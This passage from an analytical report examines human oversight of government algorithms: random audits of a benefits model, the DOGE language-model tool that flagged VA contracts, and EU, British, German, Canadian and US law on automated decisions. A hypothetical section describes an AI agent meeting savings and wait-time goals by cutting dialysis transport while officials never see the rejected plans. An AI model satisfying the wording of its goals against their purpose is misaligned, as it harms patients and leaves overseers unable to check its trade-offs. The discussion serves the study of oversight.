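Managers who examine only flagged cases learn nothing about the errors a system misses. In an invented example, a benefits agency's model flags 500 of 10,000 claims, and investigators find errors in 150 of the 500. The manager can report that 30% of the flags were right, but doesn't know how many of the other 9,500 claims contain errors.

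She therefore has staff check 400 of the unflagged claims, chosen at random. They find errors in 20, or 5%. Because this is only a sample, the true rate could be somewhat different. The usual margin of error is

2 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.02

or about two percentage points either way. The model therefore missed about 475 errors (5% of 9,500), and the true number is probably between 285 and 665. Together with the 150 it found, that makes about 625 errors, of which the model caught roughly a quarter. Without the random check no one would know whether it was catching a quarter or nearly all of them.

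The model is still useful, since a flagged claim is six times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged one. But the overall figure of 30% does not show a problem that appears when the flags are split between two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Flagged | 200 | 300 |
| Flags that found an error | 40 (20%) | 110 (37%) |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all claims | 8% | 2.4% |

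People in group A are more than three times as likely to face a needless check, and flags on them are correct only about half as often. In Amsterdam's first model, these two measures gave opposite results. Here both suggest that the model flags group A too readily, so the manager has good reason to investigate. The manager can also split the random check by group to see whose errors the model misses, although 400 claims may be too few for a clear answer.

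Random checks cost money because checking 400 files on top of 500 nearly doubles the work. A sample of 100 would cost a quarter as much, but its margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 100 to 850. A small agency could check 100 files each quarter and combine the results after a year. The checks also bother honest people, since 380 of the 400 had done nothing wrong. However, everyone the model did not select is equally likely to be picked, and nobody needs to treat a person picked at random as a suspect.

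Repeating the check shows whether the model is drifting, which means getting worse as people and circumstances change. Suppose next year's sample of 400 contains 28 errors, or 7%. If nothing had changed, chance would still produce a difference that large nearly one time in four. If the sample contained 36 errors, or 9%, chance would produce a difference of that size only about one time in forty. The manager should decide beforehand which result will prompt action, because it is tempting to dismiss a bad figure as chance afterwards.

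### What should trigger a change, and who can stop the system

The triggers below are illustrations. An agency would have to choose its own, depending on how much harm a mistake does.

| What to measure | What should trigger a review | Who should see it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags and missed errors, by group | One group's rate is 1.5 times another's for two quarters | Programme manager and an outside auditor | Pause flags for the affected group, then find the cause |
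| Overrides by staff | Almost none, or far more in one office | Programme manager and front-line staff | Read a sample of files |
| Successful objections and appeals | Several people win on the same ground | Lawyers and policy staff | Stop similar decisions and reopen old ones |
| Drift | Missed errors rise by more than chance would explain | Data team and programme manager | Retrain the model, or refer the threshold to whoever set it |
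| Changes of use | Anyone opens data for a purpose outside the rules | Data protection officer | Block access the same day |

A change in the law should also trigger a review, because monitoring figures alone will not reveal every problem. The Australian welfare software became unlawful when parliament changed one word, although its error rate stayed the same.

Someone outside the programme should see the error figures, because its manager may have promised savings that depend on the system. A front-line official should be able to raise an alarm without going through that manager. Palmen's memo shows the risk of letting the people responsible for a problem decide whether to act on a warning about it.

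The power to stop a system is of limited use if anyone can restart it without fixing the problem. The Dutch tax authority has an algorithm for detecting carousel fraud, in which a company in a chain of traders charges VAT and keeps it. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer, the authority switched the algorithm off on 20 January 2021 because it broke privacy law. Seven days later, the authority decided to accept the risks and switched it on again, with a plan to fix the problems. More than four years later, the auditors found that the required impact assessment still did not exist.

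The tax authority also had no plan for monitoring what the algorithm achieved and had never decided how well it needed to perform. It credits the algorithm with finding six fraudsters in 2022 and preventing about €522,000 of damage, while carousel fraud may cost the country €1.5 billion a year. Without a standard set in advance, it is hard to say whether finding six fraudsters is a disappointing result or a very good one for an inexpensive search.

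The programme manager should therefore be able to pause a system immediately, but restarting it should require written conditions and the approval of someone who doesn't answer for its results. If the system selects claims for investigation, staff can go back to random selection during the pause. If it pays benefits, switching it off could leave families without rent money, so the agency needs a fallback, such as repeating last month's payment and correcting it later.

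### Measuring what happens to people

A system can pass all these tests and still do little good. In 2026 the CPB, the Dutch government's economic planning bureau, published guidance on measuring the social effects of algorithms. It gives the example of a municipality that bought a car to scan number plates (Gemeente.nu, *CPB*, 2026). The car checked far more vehicles than an inspector on foot, found more violations and lowered the cost of checks. It also led to more formal objections and more paperwork for residents, which nobody had planned for.

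The CPB advises agencies to choose a measure that fits the purpose. For inspections, this might be how often a check finds something. For algorithms that advise officials, it is whether the officials' decisions improve, and for interventions, it is whether people's lives change. The last measure is the right one for the parent-support algorithm. The 536 lower repayments are encouraging, but some of those parents might have corrected their details anyway. The service would need to know how many parents avoided problem debts because of the guide.

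To find out whether its guides help, the service needs a comparison group, and the CPB recommends planning for one while setting up the process. If there are too few guides for all the parents who need one, the service could draw lots among parents with similar needs, then compare the debts of those who got a guide and those who didn't a year later. Some parents have to go without when guides are scarce, however they are assigned, so a lottery is less harsh than it sounds. The most urgent cases could get a guide without entering the lottery.

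### Systems missing from the register

In October 2026 the Dutch government published two studies by its internal audit service, which Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises. For one study, the auditors visited eight national organisations to see how they used the government's framework for managing algorithms. Six had hardly known about it. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. The framework also focuses on AI and covers simpler tools for selecting people by risk less thoroughly. The parent-support algorithm is one of these simpler tools, since it no longer learns or predicts anything.

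The other study covered 37 entries from ten organisations in the public register. Staff nearly always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but in the field for weighing pros and cons they listed almost only pros. They left the field for impact assessments empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. If the parent-support algorithm were registered with an entry of this quality, parents could find out that it exists but not who can read their conversations.

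Half of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. The procurement problem that Mulligan and Bamberger described thus recurs after the purchase. If a vendor changes a threshold in an update, an agency that never listed the product probably has nobody checking the effect. One organisation did better by naming a person responsible for each algorithm. The auditors note that this takes more work but brings control closer to daily practice.

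### Using oversight to give staff more freedom

Managers often restrict what staff may decide because decisions are easier to audit when everyone follows the same steps. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue that AI can ease this trade-off between discretion and accountability. When software records how officials reach their decisions and picks out unusual patterns, managers can let officials depart from the standard answer and still hold them to account. Goldsmith and Yang call this accountable discretion.

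In some cases, the law allows the benefits service to reduce or cancel a repayment that would be disproportionate, as the finance minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (20 June 2025). A nervous manager might let only a few senior staff use this power. If each use were recorded with the amount and the reason, the manager could give the power to all the guides and look into any office that cancelled far more, or far less, than the others.

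Goldsmith and Yang offer a conceptual argument with selected examples, some of which count against it. In Brazil's environmental police, commanders could follow patrols and review interventions in real time. Officers said they began to favour what the dashboard counted, such as the frequency of patrols, over their own judgement of the situation. Danish caseworkers noticed that risk scores drew attention towards easier clients. An older Dutch study of subsidies found that digital monitoring recorded what officials decided but not how much discretion they had used.

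Recording decisions gives staff more freedom only if managers don't punish them for using it, for example by setting a performance target for how often they override the system.

### Profiling that should end

Amnesty International thinks better monitoring is not enough and wants a ban on governments' use of algorithms for risk profiling. It wants agencies to stop using them now, without waiting for a law, and points out that there is strikingly little evidence that the algorithms work (Van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*).

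An agency with good records could answer the point about evidence. In the invented example, 500 random checks would find about 31 errors and affect 469 blameless people, compared with 150 errors and 350 blameless people under profiling. Few Dutch agencies seem able to produce such figures, given that auditors found measurable indicators for only two of the algorithms they examined. Until an agency can show that its profiling works, Amnesty has a reasonable case for stopping it, because officials are asking people to live under suspicion for a gain that nobody has demonstrated.

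Someone can accept that a model finds five times as many errors as random selection and still object that the state should not treat a person as suspect because she resembles others who made mistakes. That objection cannot be resolved with better monitoring figures. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised much the same one about Smart Check.

A ban would need a careful definition. The parent-support algorithm ranks people by repayments they already owe, and a law against all ranking by risk might end the offers of help along with the fraud scores. The Dutch parliament could ban predictions based on personal characteristics and still allow lists based on what has already happened in someone's case. Its members, who can be voted out if people disagree, should decide whether to give up finding the extra 119 errors in the example to do so.

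## Policy written as a prompt: contract review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

An investigator had to infer the criteria used by the Dutch benefits service's risk model from its scores. The criteria for a language model are easier to find because someone has written them in ordinary words. A language model learns from a vast amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and people direct it with written instructions called a prompt. An agency can paste in a contract, ask whether the service is essential, and get an answer with reasons in seconds.

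The agency doesn't need a target variable, a file of past cases or a numerical threshold, but it still faces the questions behind them. If the prompt doesn't define "essential", the model uses a meaning drawn from its training text, and it may use a different one for the next contract. Officials also have to interpret vague words, as Lipsky's street-level workers did every day. But an official can phone the hospital to ask what a contract is for, and if she interprets a word badly, the mistake affects only her own files.

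### A tool written in two days

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for veterans, had 76,000 contracts by its own count. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, arrived on 17 March. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then led. By the end of his second day he had a tool that used a language model to pick out contracts the department might cancel, which he labelled "MUNCHABLE".

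ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and published its investigation in June 2025. The software put each contract through the model twice, first to extract facts such as the supplier and the total value, then to decide whether the contract was munchable. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate. The opening pages of a government contract contain little more than summary information. OpenAI had models that could take in over fifty times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department was already paying for.

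The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it had an outdated version of the contract or copied an unrelated number from the page. Public databases held the correct figures. Lavingia said VA staff later fixed these errors, which are administrative errors in Santoro's sense. A newer model with the full text and the official figures would avoid most of them, but it still couldn't determine which services the department ought to value.

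### What counted as care

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces much of the prompt, which ranked services by their distance from a patient. Level 0 was "direct patient care", such as a bedside nurse, and level 1 was necessary consultants whose work the department could not bring in-house. The model was to spare both. It was to label as "munchable" anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any service that the department's own employees could easily take over.

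Hospitals depend on many people who have no direct contact with patients, but the test measured a contract's distance from patient care rather than the need for it, so an essential contract could fail. The model flagged several internet service contracts on the grounds that connectivity was far removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it. It also flagged many audit and compliance contracts, although Lavingia had listed such work as an exception. In one case, it described the service as essential to accurate medical records and billing, but recommended cancellation because this was a "soft service". In GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, the reporter Brandon Roberts calls this focus on direct care a "baked-in assumption" about who takes part in care.

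Some instructions contradicted each other. Lavingia told the model to keep "maintenance of critical medical equipment" and to cancel "healthcare technology management", a common name for maintaining medical equipment. He also told it to distinguish clinical from "psychosocial support", but didn't say which to keep.

For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field. It recommended cancellation anyway, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients. The prompt had no rule for missing information, so the model treated it as a reason to cancel. If Lavingia had chosen the opposite default, someone would have had to look up what the contract was for.

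DOGE staff revised the prompt after seeing results. Lavingia thinks a colleague probably complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". The clarifications he added all dealt with contracts that the model had wrongly failed to flag. The equivalent change in the rent supplement system would have been to lower the threshold, and the designers could have calculated how many more tenants would get a letter. The sentences added to the prompt also led the model to flag more contracts, but their wording doesn't show how many more.

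### One contract, four instructions

In an invented example, a firm drives veterans to a VA hospital for dialysis. Each instruction below sounds like a sensible way to protect essential services.

| Instruction to the model | Likely reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep contracts for direct patient care | Driving is not an examination, a procedure or medication | Cancel |
| Keep contracts that directly support patient care | Patients can't have dialysis unless they get there | Keep |
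| Keep contracts that directly support patient care, unless employees could do the work | Employees can drive | Cancel |
| Keep contracts that directly support patient care, unless employees are available to do the work | The department has a hiring freeze and no spare drivers | Keep |

Each change to the instruction reverses the result, although the contract stays the same and the model makes no mistake. The real prompt contained versions of the first two instructions. Lavingia wrote "direct patient care" in one place, and in another he protected computer systems "directly supporting patient care".

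Anyone can calculate from numerical weights, such as those in the lung score, the exact point at which two candidates swap places, but the effect of a prompt's wording can only be found by testing it. Even under its 30-day deadline, the department had time to run two versions of the prompt on the same 500 contracts and ask hospital staff to read the ones whose label changed. If 40 changed, those 40 would show what the extra word does in practice, much as the transplant network's simulations showed what a higher weight would do.

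### Who should have chosen the words

Some of Lavingia's decisions, such as how to split the task into two passes, were appropriate for a designer to make, but most of the important ones were not. The President appoints the Secretary in the table, who heads the department.

| Wording | The choice it contained | Who should have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "direct patient care", cancel what is layers away | Which services veterans' health depends on | The Secretary, after asking hospital staff and veterans |
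| Cancel what employees could easily do | Whether to hire people or pay a firm | The Secretary and hospital managers, within the budget Congress sets |
| Cancel "support for specific initiatives (like PACT Act)" | How much help to buy for carrying out a law | Congress for the duty, the Secretary for the means |
| Cancel diversity initiatives | Whether to end them, and what belongs in the category | The President for the policy, the department's lawyers for the definition |
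| Separate clinical from "psychosocial support" | Whether counselling and social support count as care | Congress where a law requires them, otherwise the Secretary with clinicians |
| "Be more aggressive" about certain contracts | How many useful contracts to put at risk to find a wasteful one | The Secretary, in writing |
| No rule for missing information | Who must prove their case when the facts are unknown | Senior contracting officials |

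The President had a democratic mandate to order the review and to end diversity programmes. But his order did not define direct patient care, and an engineer on his second day in the job had no authority to define it. The prompt's entry on the PACT Act is the hardest to defend. Congress passed that law in 2022 to extend care and benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, and the prompt listed support for it as work to cut, alongside event planning and PowerPoint slides.

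The instruction about employees also conflicted with government policy. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because staff could supposedly do the work, while the department had a hiring freeze and officials hoped to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia conceded that some of this work might be better left to outside firms. Cary Coglianese, who generally defends automated administration, told ProPublica that bringing such tasks in-house could take staff away from patients. He also doubted that off-the-shelf language models were reliable enough for a task this complex. He and Lai set the condition that an automated task must have a goal precise enough to write as mathematics, and the prompt does not meet it.

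Lavingia did not claim that his tool could settle these questions. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", he told ProPublica. He blamed a lack of time and proper tools, and said he knew that other people would vet the list. In late March he also published a version of the code so that anyone could see how the department was thinking about cuts. Most agencies in this field have been less open. Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reports that DOGE dismissed him after he discussed his work with a magazine.

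### What officials checked

Lavingia sorted the list with the munchable contracts at the top and gave it to VA employees. According to the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times before cancelling anything. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Many people inside the department told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. DOGE was already naming contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived, and staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend one in no more than 255 characters, which is hardly enough to explain why a research project needs a particular database.

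The reporters identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department then cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The much larger totals in the news are a poor measure of the tool's effect. PubKGroup's *VA Targets 585 ‘Non-Mission Critical’ Contracts for Elimination*, for example, describes a wider review of 2,000 professional services contracts.

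In June 2025, Democratic members of Congress complained that the process had lacked individual human review, according to CDO Magazine's *Lawmakers Question VA’s Use of AI to Cancel Contracts* (2025). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general's office reported in September 2026 that, of 2,210 contracts and orders it reviewed, the department had ended 435, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775 (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The department had originally put the figure at $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*).

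The 1,775 are the best evidence for the department's claim that people made the decisions, because a department that blindly followed a list would have ended far more contracts. But the inspector general's 2,210 items may not be the contracts that the tool flagged, although the two lists are about the same length.

According to *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026), the auditors also found that the department had generally followed the rules for ending contracts, although some staff had only hours for hundreds of reviews. Someone with 200 contracts and an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Reading the 2,500 words that the model received takes about ten minutes, so that reviewer could not have read even those. The rules were also easy to meet, because the department ended these contracts "for convenience", which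 means only that it considered ending them to be in the government's interest.

Officials said the cuts had "no negative impact". *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency*, from the government watchdog POGO, disputes this, saying the cancelled contracts included critical medical services. Settling the disagreement would require evidence of what happened to patients and research after each contract ended, not just a count of contracts.

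Claims about savings need the same kind of follow-up. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that its contract terminations in 2025 could save more than $10.5 billion. MeriTalk reported that about 95% of the estimated savings came from ending 30 technology contracts, and that the department kept buying the same things elsewhere.

### Values laundering

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, hopes AI can make government "scrutable", meaning that courts, Congress and the public can understand what it does. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), he divides administrative decisions into three types. The first is high-volume decisions made under fairly fixed criteria, such as disability claims. The second is technical rules based on a large body of evidence, such as air quality standards. The third is choices between values on which reasonable people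 disagree, such as how much privacy to give up for security.

He expects AI to help a great deal with the first type and to make the evidence behind the second easier to produce and check. He argues that the third needs "democratic legitimation that technical systems, no matter how capable, cannot supply". A system that appears to settle such choices without people risks what he calls "values laundering", in which a value judgement passes for a neutral technical result. He wants AI to set out the options and show who gains and who loses under each, and democratic institutions to make the decision.

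The VA review shows how easily someone can mistake the third type for the first. The categories depended on contested judgements about what veterans need, but the task looked like routine sorting, with tens of thousands of files, a list of categories and one label per file. An official who sees "MUNCHABLE" beside a contract in a spreadsheet will probably take the label as a fact about the contract, when it is partly one engineer's opinion about how hospitals work.

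Caputo also distinguishes between two things outsiders need to understand, the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it. Anyone could read the prompt, so the department was unusually open about some of its reasons, but it did badly at showing who was responsible, since even its own staff could not tell who had decided.

He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He also proposes that they follow a formal process whenever an update in effect changes the rule the system applies. Making a prompt "more aggressive" should count as such an update. So should replacing the model while keeping the same prompt, if tests show that the new model applies the word "essential" differently.

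His remedies would be harder to apply here than to a regulation, because American law exempts government contracts from public rulemaking, the gap that Mulligan and Bamberger identified. He also accepts that Congress often cannot or will not decide. In practice, democratic authorisation may then mean that a named official who answers to an elected one signs a definition of "essential" and defends it in public. That is weaker than a statute, but it would have been much better than what happened at the VA.

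### Claims and inspections

Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. The VA alone lists 367 systems, some of which help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). In March 2025, a senior VA official told DOGE that the department received over 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide each one. A small pilot had decided 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and the official wanted AI and other automation to help raise that share to 30% or more.

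Much faster decisions would help people who are ill and waiting for money. The criteria are also more settled than for contracts. Congress has already answered the question that the ceiling lifts raised. When the evidence for and against a veteran's claim is about equal, the law gives the veteran the benefit of the doubt. If a designer told a model to reject any claim without clear evidence, that one instruction would contradict the law. The department could check for this by giving the model test claims with evenly balanced evidence and confirming that it decides them in the veteran's favor.

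The inspector general's office also uses a language model, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaires and physical observations for audits of health care facilities, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). If an inspector asks it for "significant" problems, it will determine which complaints are too minor to mention. Inspectors could check what it omits by reading a random sample of the transcripts in full. They know the danger, since their office criticised the department for giving clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited its ability to monitor errors, FedScoop reported.

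### Agents that settle trade-offs on the way

Lavingia's tool gave each contract one label, which an official could at least compare with the file. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal and sets itself smaller goals. Santoro argues that such a system settles the trade-offs between goals before any official sees a result. In his hypothetical city, officials let a management platform set its own intermediate objectives as it balances costs, environmental targets and performance. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Police patrols increase where officers have recorded more incidents, so officers record even more there. Although no single step is clearly wrong, officials cannot fully explain how the platform resolved the trade-offs.

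The same thing could happen with hospital contracts. Suppose the VA tells an agent to save $50 million a year without lengthening the average wait for an appointment. The agent compares thousands of combinations of contract changes and proposes a plan that includes ending the contract for driving patients to dialysis. Average waits don't rise, because patients without cars stop booking. The agent has in effect prioritized the savings over those patients, because nobody instructed it to consider them. The official sees that the plan meets both goals, but she doesn't see the plans the agent rejected.

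One of Santoro's real examples, the Allegheny screening tool, fits his argument poorly because it doesn't set its own goals. But the problem arises whenever people give a system several goals without saying what to do when they conflict, and a more capable agent will find more ways to satisfy the wording of each goal without serving its purpose.

His remedy is to set limits before deployment, including what the system may optimise and when it must hand a decision to a person. If officials had to approve every small trade-off an agent makes, they would soon approve them unread, like the VA staff who had only hours to review hundreds of contracts. The Secretary could instead require the agent to stop whenever a plan would end a service that patients use, and to show at least one alternative, with its cost and the people who would lose from it. For the dialysis contract, the official would then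 see that keeping the drivers costs, say, $400,000 a year, and could decide whether to look for that money elsewhere.

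## What the law reserves for people

A law requiring a human decision would have changed little in the VA contract review, because officials were already signing the cancellations. Yet most laws on automated government focus on the final decision. Some forbid software to make it, while others let software decide and give the affected person a right to reach a human afterwards.

### Germany's ban where the law leaves a choice

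Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) illustrates the difference with a health authority that inspects fruit sellers. The law doesn't define "rotten", so the inspector has to assess whether the fruit is rotten. If it is, the law gives her discretion to choose between closing the shop, fining the owner and publishing the finding in the local paper. German courts recognise a margin of assessment only in particular kinds of case, so the ban on full automation applies mainly to decisions that involve discretion.

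The rule gives parliament a simple way to control automation. Legislators who want software to issue a decision must first remove the official's discretion from the statute, and they must do so in public. They can also prevent automation by adding discretion. A rule like this would have barred Australia's automatic cancellations from the day its parliament changed "must" to "may", although someone would still have had to notice that the change made them unlawful.

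The rule is broad, though, and covers some discretion that Covilla thinks software could exercise well, such as choosing which fruit sellers to inspect, because that choice depends on patterns in past data. He also reports the criticism that the ban hinders the use of software to analyse complicated facts. That criticism seems overstated, since the ban covers only decisions that software makes alone, and an official can use any analysis before deciding. This freedom is also the rule's main weakness, because section 35a does not regulate software that only advises.

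German welfare offices also follow a looser rule in the social code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Spain's law on automated administration does not mention discretion, and Covilla interprets this omission as permission to automate discretionary decisions.

### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The most important exception for governments allows a national or EU law to authorise such decisions if that law includes suitable safeguards.

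The word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, because an agency can put a person at the end of the process and say that she decides. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

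The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company would have owed the woman the protection of Article 22. A public agency that buys risk scores, or gets them from another department, therefore can't assume the scores are only advice.

The court gave no figure for how strongly a score must influence a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. An agency whose officials depart from the score in one case out of five can't be sure whether the ruling covers it. The ruling applies the legal protection when the score is produced rather than at the final sign-off, but it doesn't say who should choose what the score predicts.

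### Britain's safeguards after the decision

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that, since 5 February 2026, British law has required four safeguards when software alone makes a significant decision using personal data. The person must be told about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The EU rule prohibits such decisions, with listed exceptions, whereas the British rule generally permits them, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

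The safeguards don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if an AI system strongly influenced the outcome. The agency is the first to judge whether its own staff's involvement was meaningful.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and Article 5 bans some uses. For example, governments may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting. They also may not use a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Most of these bans have applied since February 2025.

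The EU AI Act permits the use of AI systems in decisions on essential public benefits but classes them as "high-risk". It divides responsibility for such systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much.

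Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an authority that deploys a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would rule out an arrangement like the Australian one, where aged care assessors cannot change a support level. The authority must also monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe who will be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system and where someone can complain.

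None of these three articles binds a benefits agency yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them.

| Part of the Act | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Most bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who did not consent | 2 December 2026 |
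| Articles 14, 26 and 27 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Public authorities may have even longer for systems already in use, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make those systems comply. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover a calculation like Robodebt's division by 26.

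### Canada's levels and the American memorandum

Canada decides how much human involvement to require by estimating the harm a system could do. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects of its decisions | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
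|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The last column is unusual because it gives politicians a say before a system handles any cases. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the method deducts 15% from the score if they have enough safeguards in place, such as consultation and testing. Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum, so a system that starts at 55% falls to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. These safeguards are a reason to trust the system more, but they don't make a wrong refusal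 easier to reverse.

The United States has no general statute on automated federal decisions. The main rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum defines a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to important government services. An official's signature alone doesn't take a system out of this category, because the test is how much the decision relies on the output.

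Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment in which an official accepts the remaining risk. The agency must then monitor the system while it runs, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to a timely human review where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical work. The executive branch set these rules for itself, so a later administration can withdraw them as easily as this one replaced its predecessor's.

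### One refusal under three sets of rules

Suppose that, under the law, an agency "may" pay a heating grant to households in serious hardship. A model scores each applicant out of 100 on how likely they are to fall behind on energy bills, and anyone who scores below 40 gets nothing. Leila scores 38. Her boiler broke last week and she spent the rent money on repairs, but the model's data doesn't include this.

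The software might send the refusal itself, or an official might see the score and confirm it. For Germany, we assume the general act, not the social code, covers the grant. For Canada, we assume the system scored 55% before any deduction.

| Rules | Software refuses alone | An official confirms the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Unlawful, because "may" leaves discretion | Allowed, but a court can annul the refusal if she never considered any other answer |
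| Britain, Article 22C | Allowed under data protection law, but a person must step in if Leila asks | The four safeguards don't apply if the official's involvement was meaningful |
| Canada, the Directive | Barred at level III, allowed after the deduction to level II | Allowed at either level |

In Germany a person must actually consider Leila's circumstances before the letter goes out. In Britain nobody has to act until Leila objects, so she has to know that she can object and manage to do it while living in a cold flat. Ordinary British public law might still help her, because an agency with discretion must not apply a rule so rigidly that it ignores exceptional cases.

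Under the British rules, if an official reads Leila's file properly and refuses, she loses the specific right to have another person review the decision, although she may have an ordinary appeal. That makes sense if the official's judgement is good, but the experiments on human oversight give little reason to assume that it usually is.

None of the three regimes addresses who set the threshold at 40 or whether unpaid bills are the right measure of hardship. With a threshold of 35, Leila would have passed without anyone reading her file. A family that skips meals to pay for heating is in serious hardship but would get a low score because it always pays on time. An official could overrule that score, but only if she happened to see the file and recognised the problem.

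Some rules cover these earlier choices, but mostly by requiring documentation. The AI Act will require a provider to record what a high-risk system is designed to optimise and what its data is supposed to measure. This will make the target variable easier to find and dispute, but the provider can still choose it. In Canada, ministers must approve a level IV system, but a system for heating grants is unlikely to be classed as one.

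### What Canada's register says about the people

When a law depends on human involvement, outsiders need a way to check that people are actually involved. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

About 86% of the systems are intended for government employees, which suggests that a person stands between the software and the public. But the systems often affect people other than their users. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags high-risk travellers and goods for border officers, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost no information about how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether an officer may ignore it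 or must stop her.

Other entries, such as one for security screening, state that people make the final decision, but they seldom explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a failure. Some entries do not mention the possibility of error, even for systems that classify or summarise. Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa applications, is not listed under that name.

Das and colleagues studied departments' written records rather than officers' work, so officers may be reviewing cases carefully without recording it. They also cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had public impact assessments. That figure may overstate the problem, because the Directive would not require an assessment for an office translation tool, for example. But outsiders cannot test the claim that humans remain in charge of a system like Fuzzy Search. If the register included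 how often officers depart from a flag and how long they spend on each one, readers could at least tell a real review from a formality.

### What the official knew about the system

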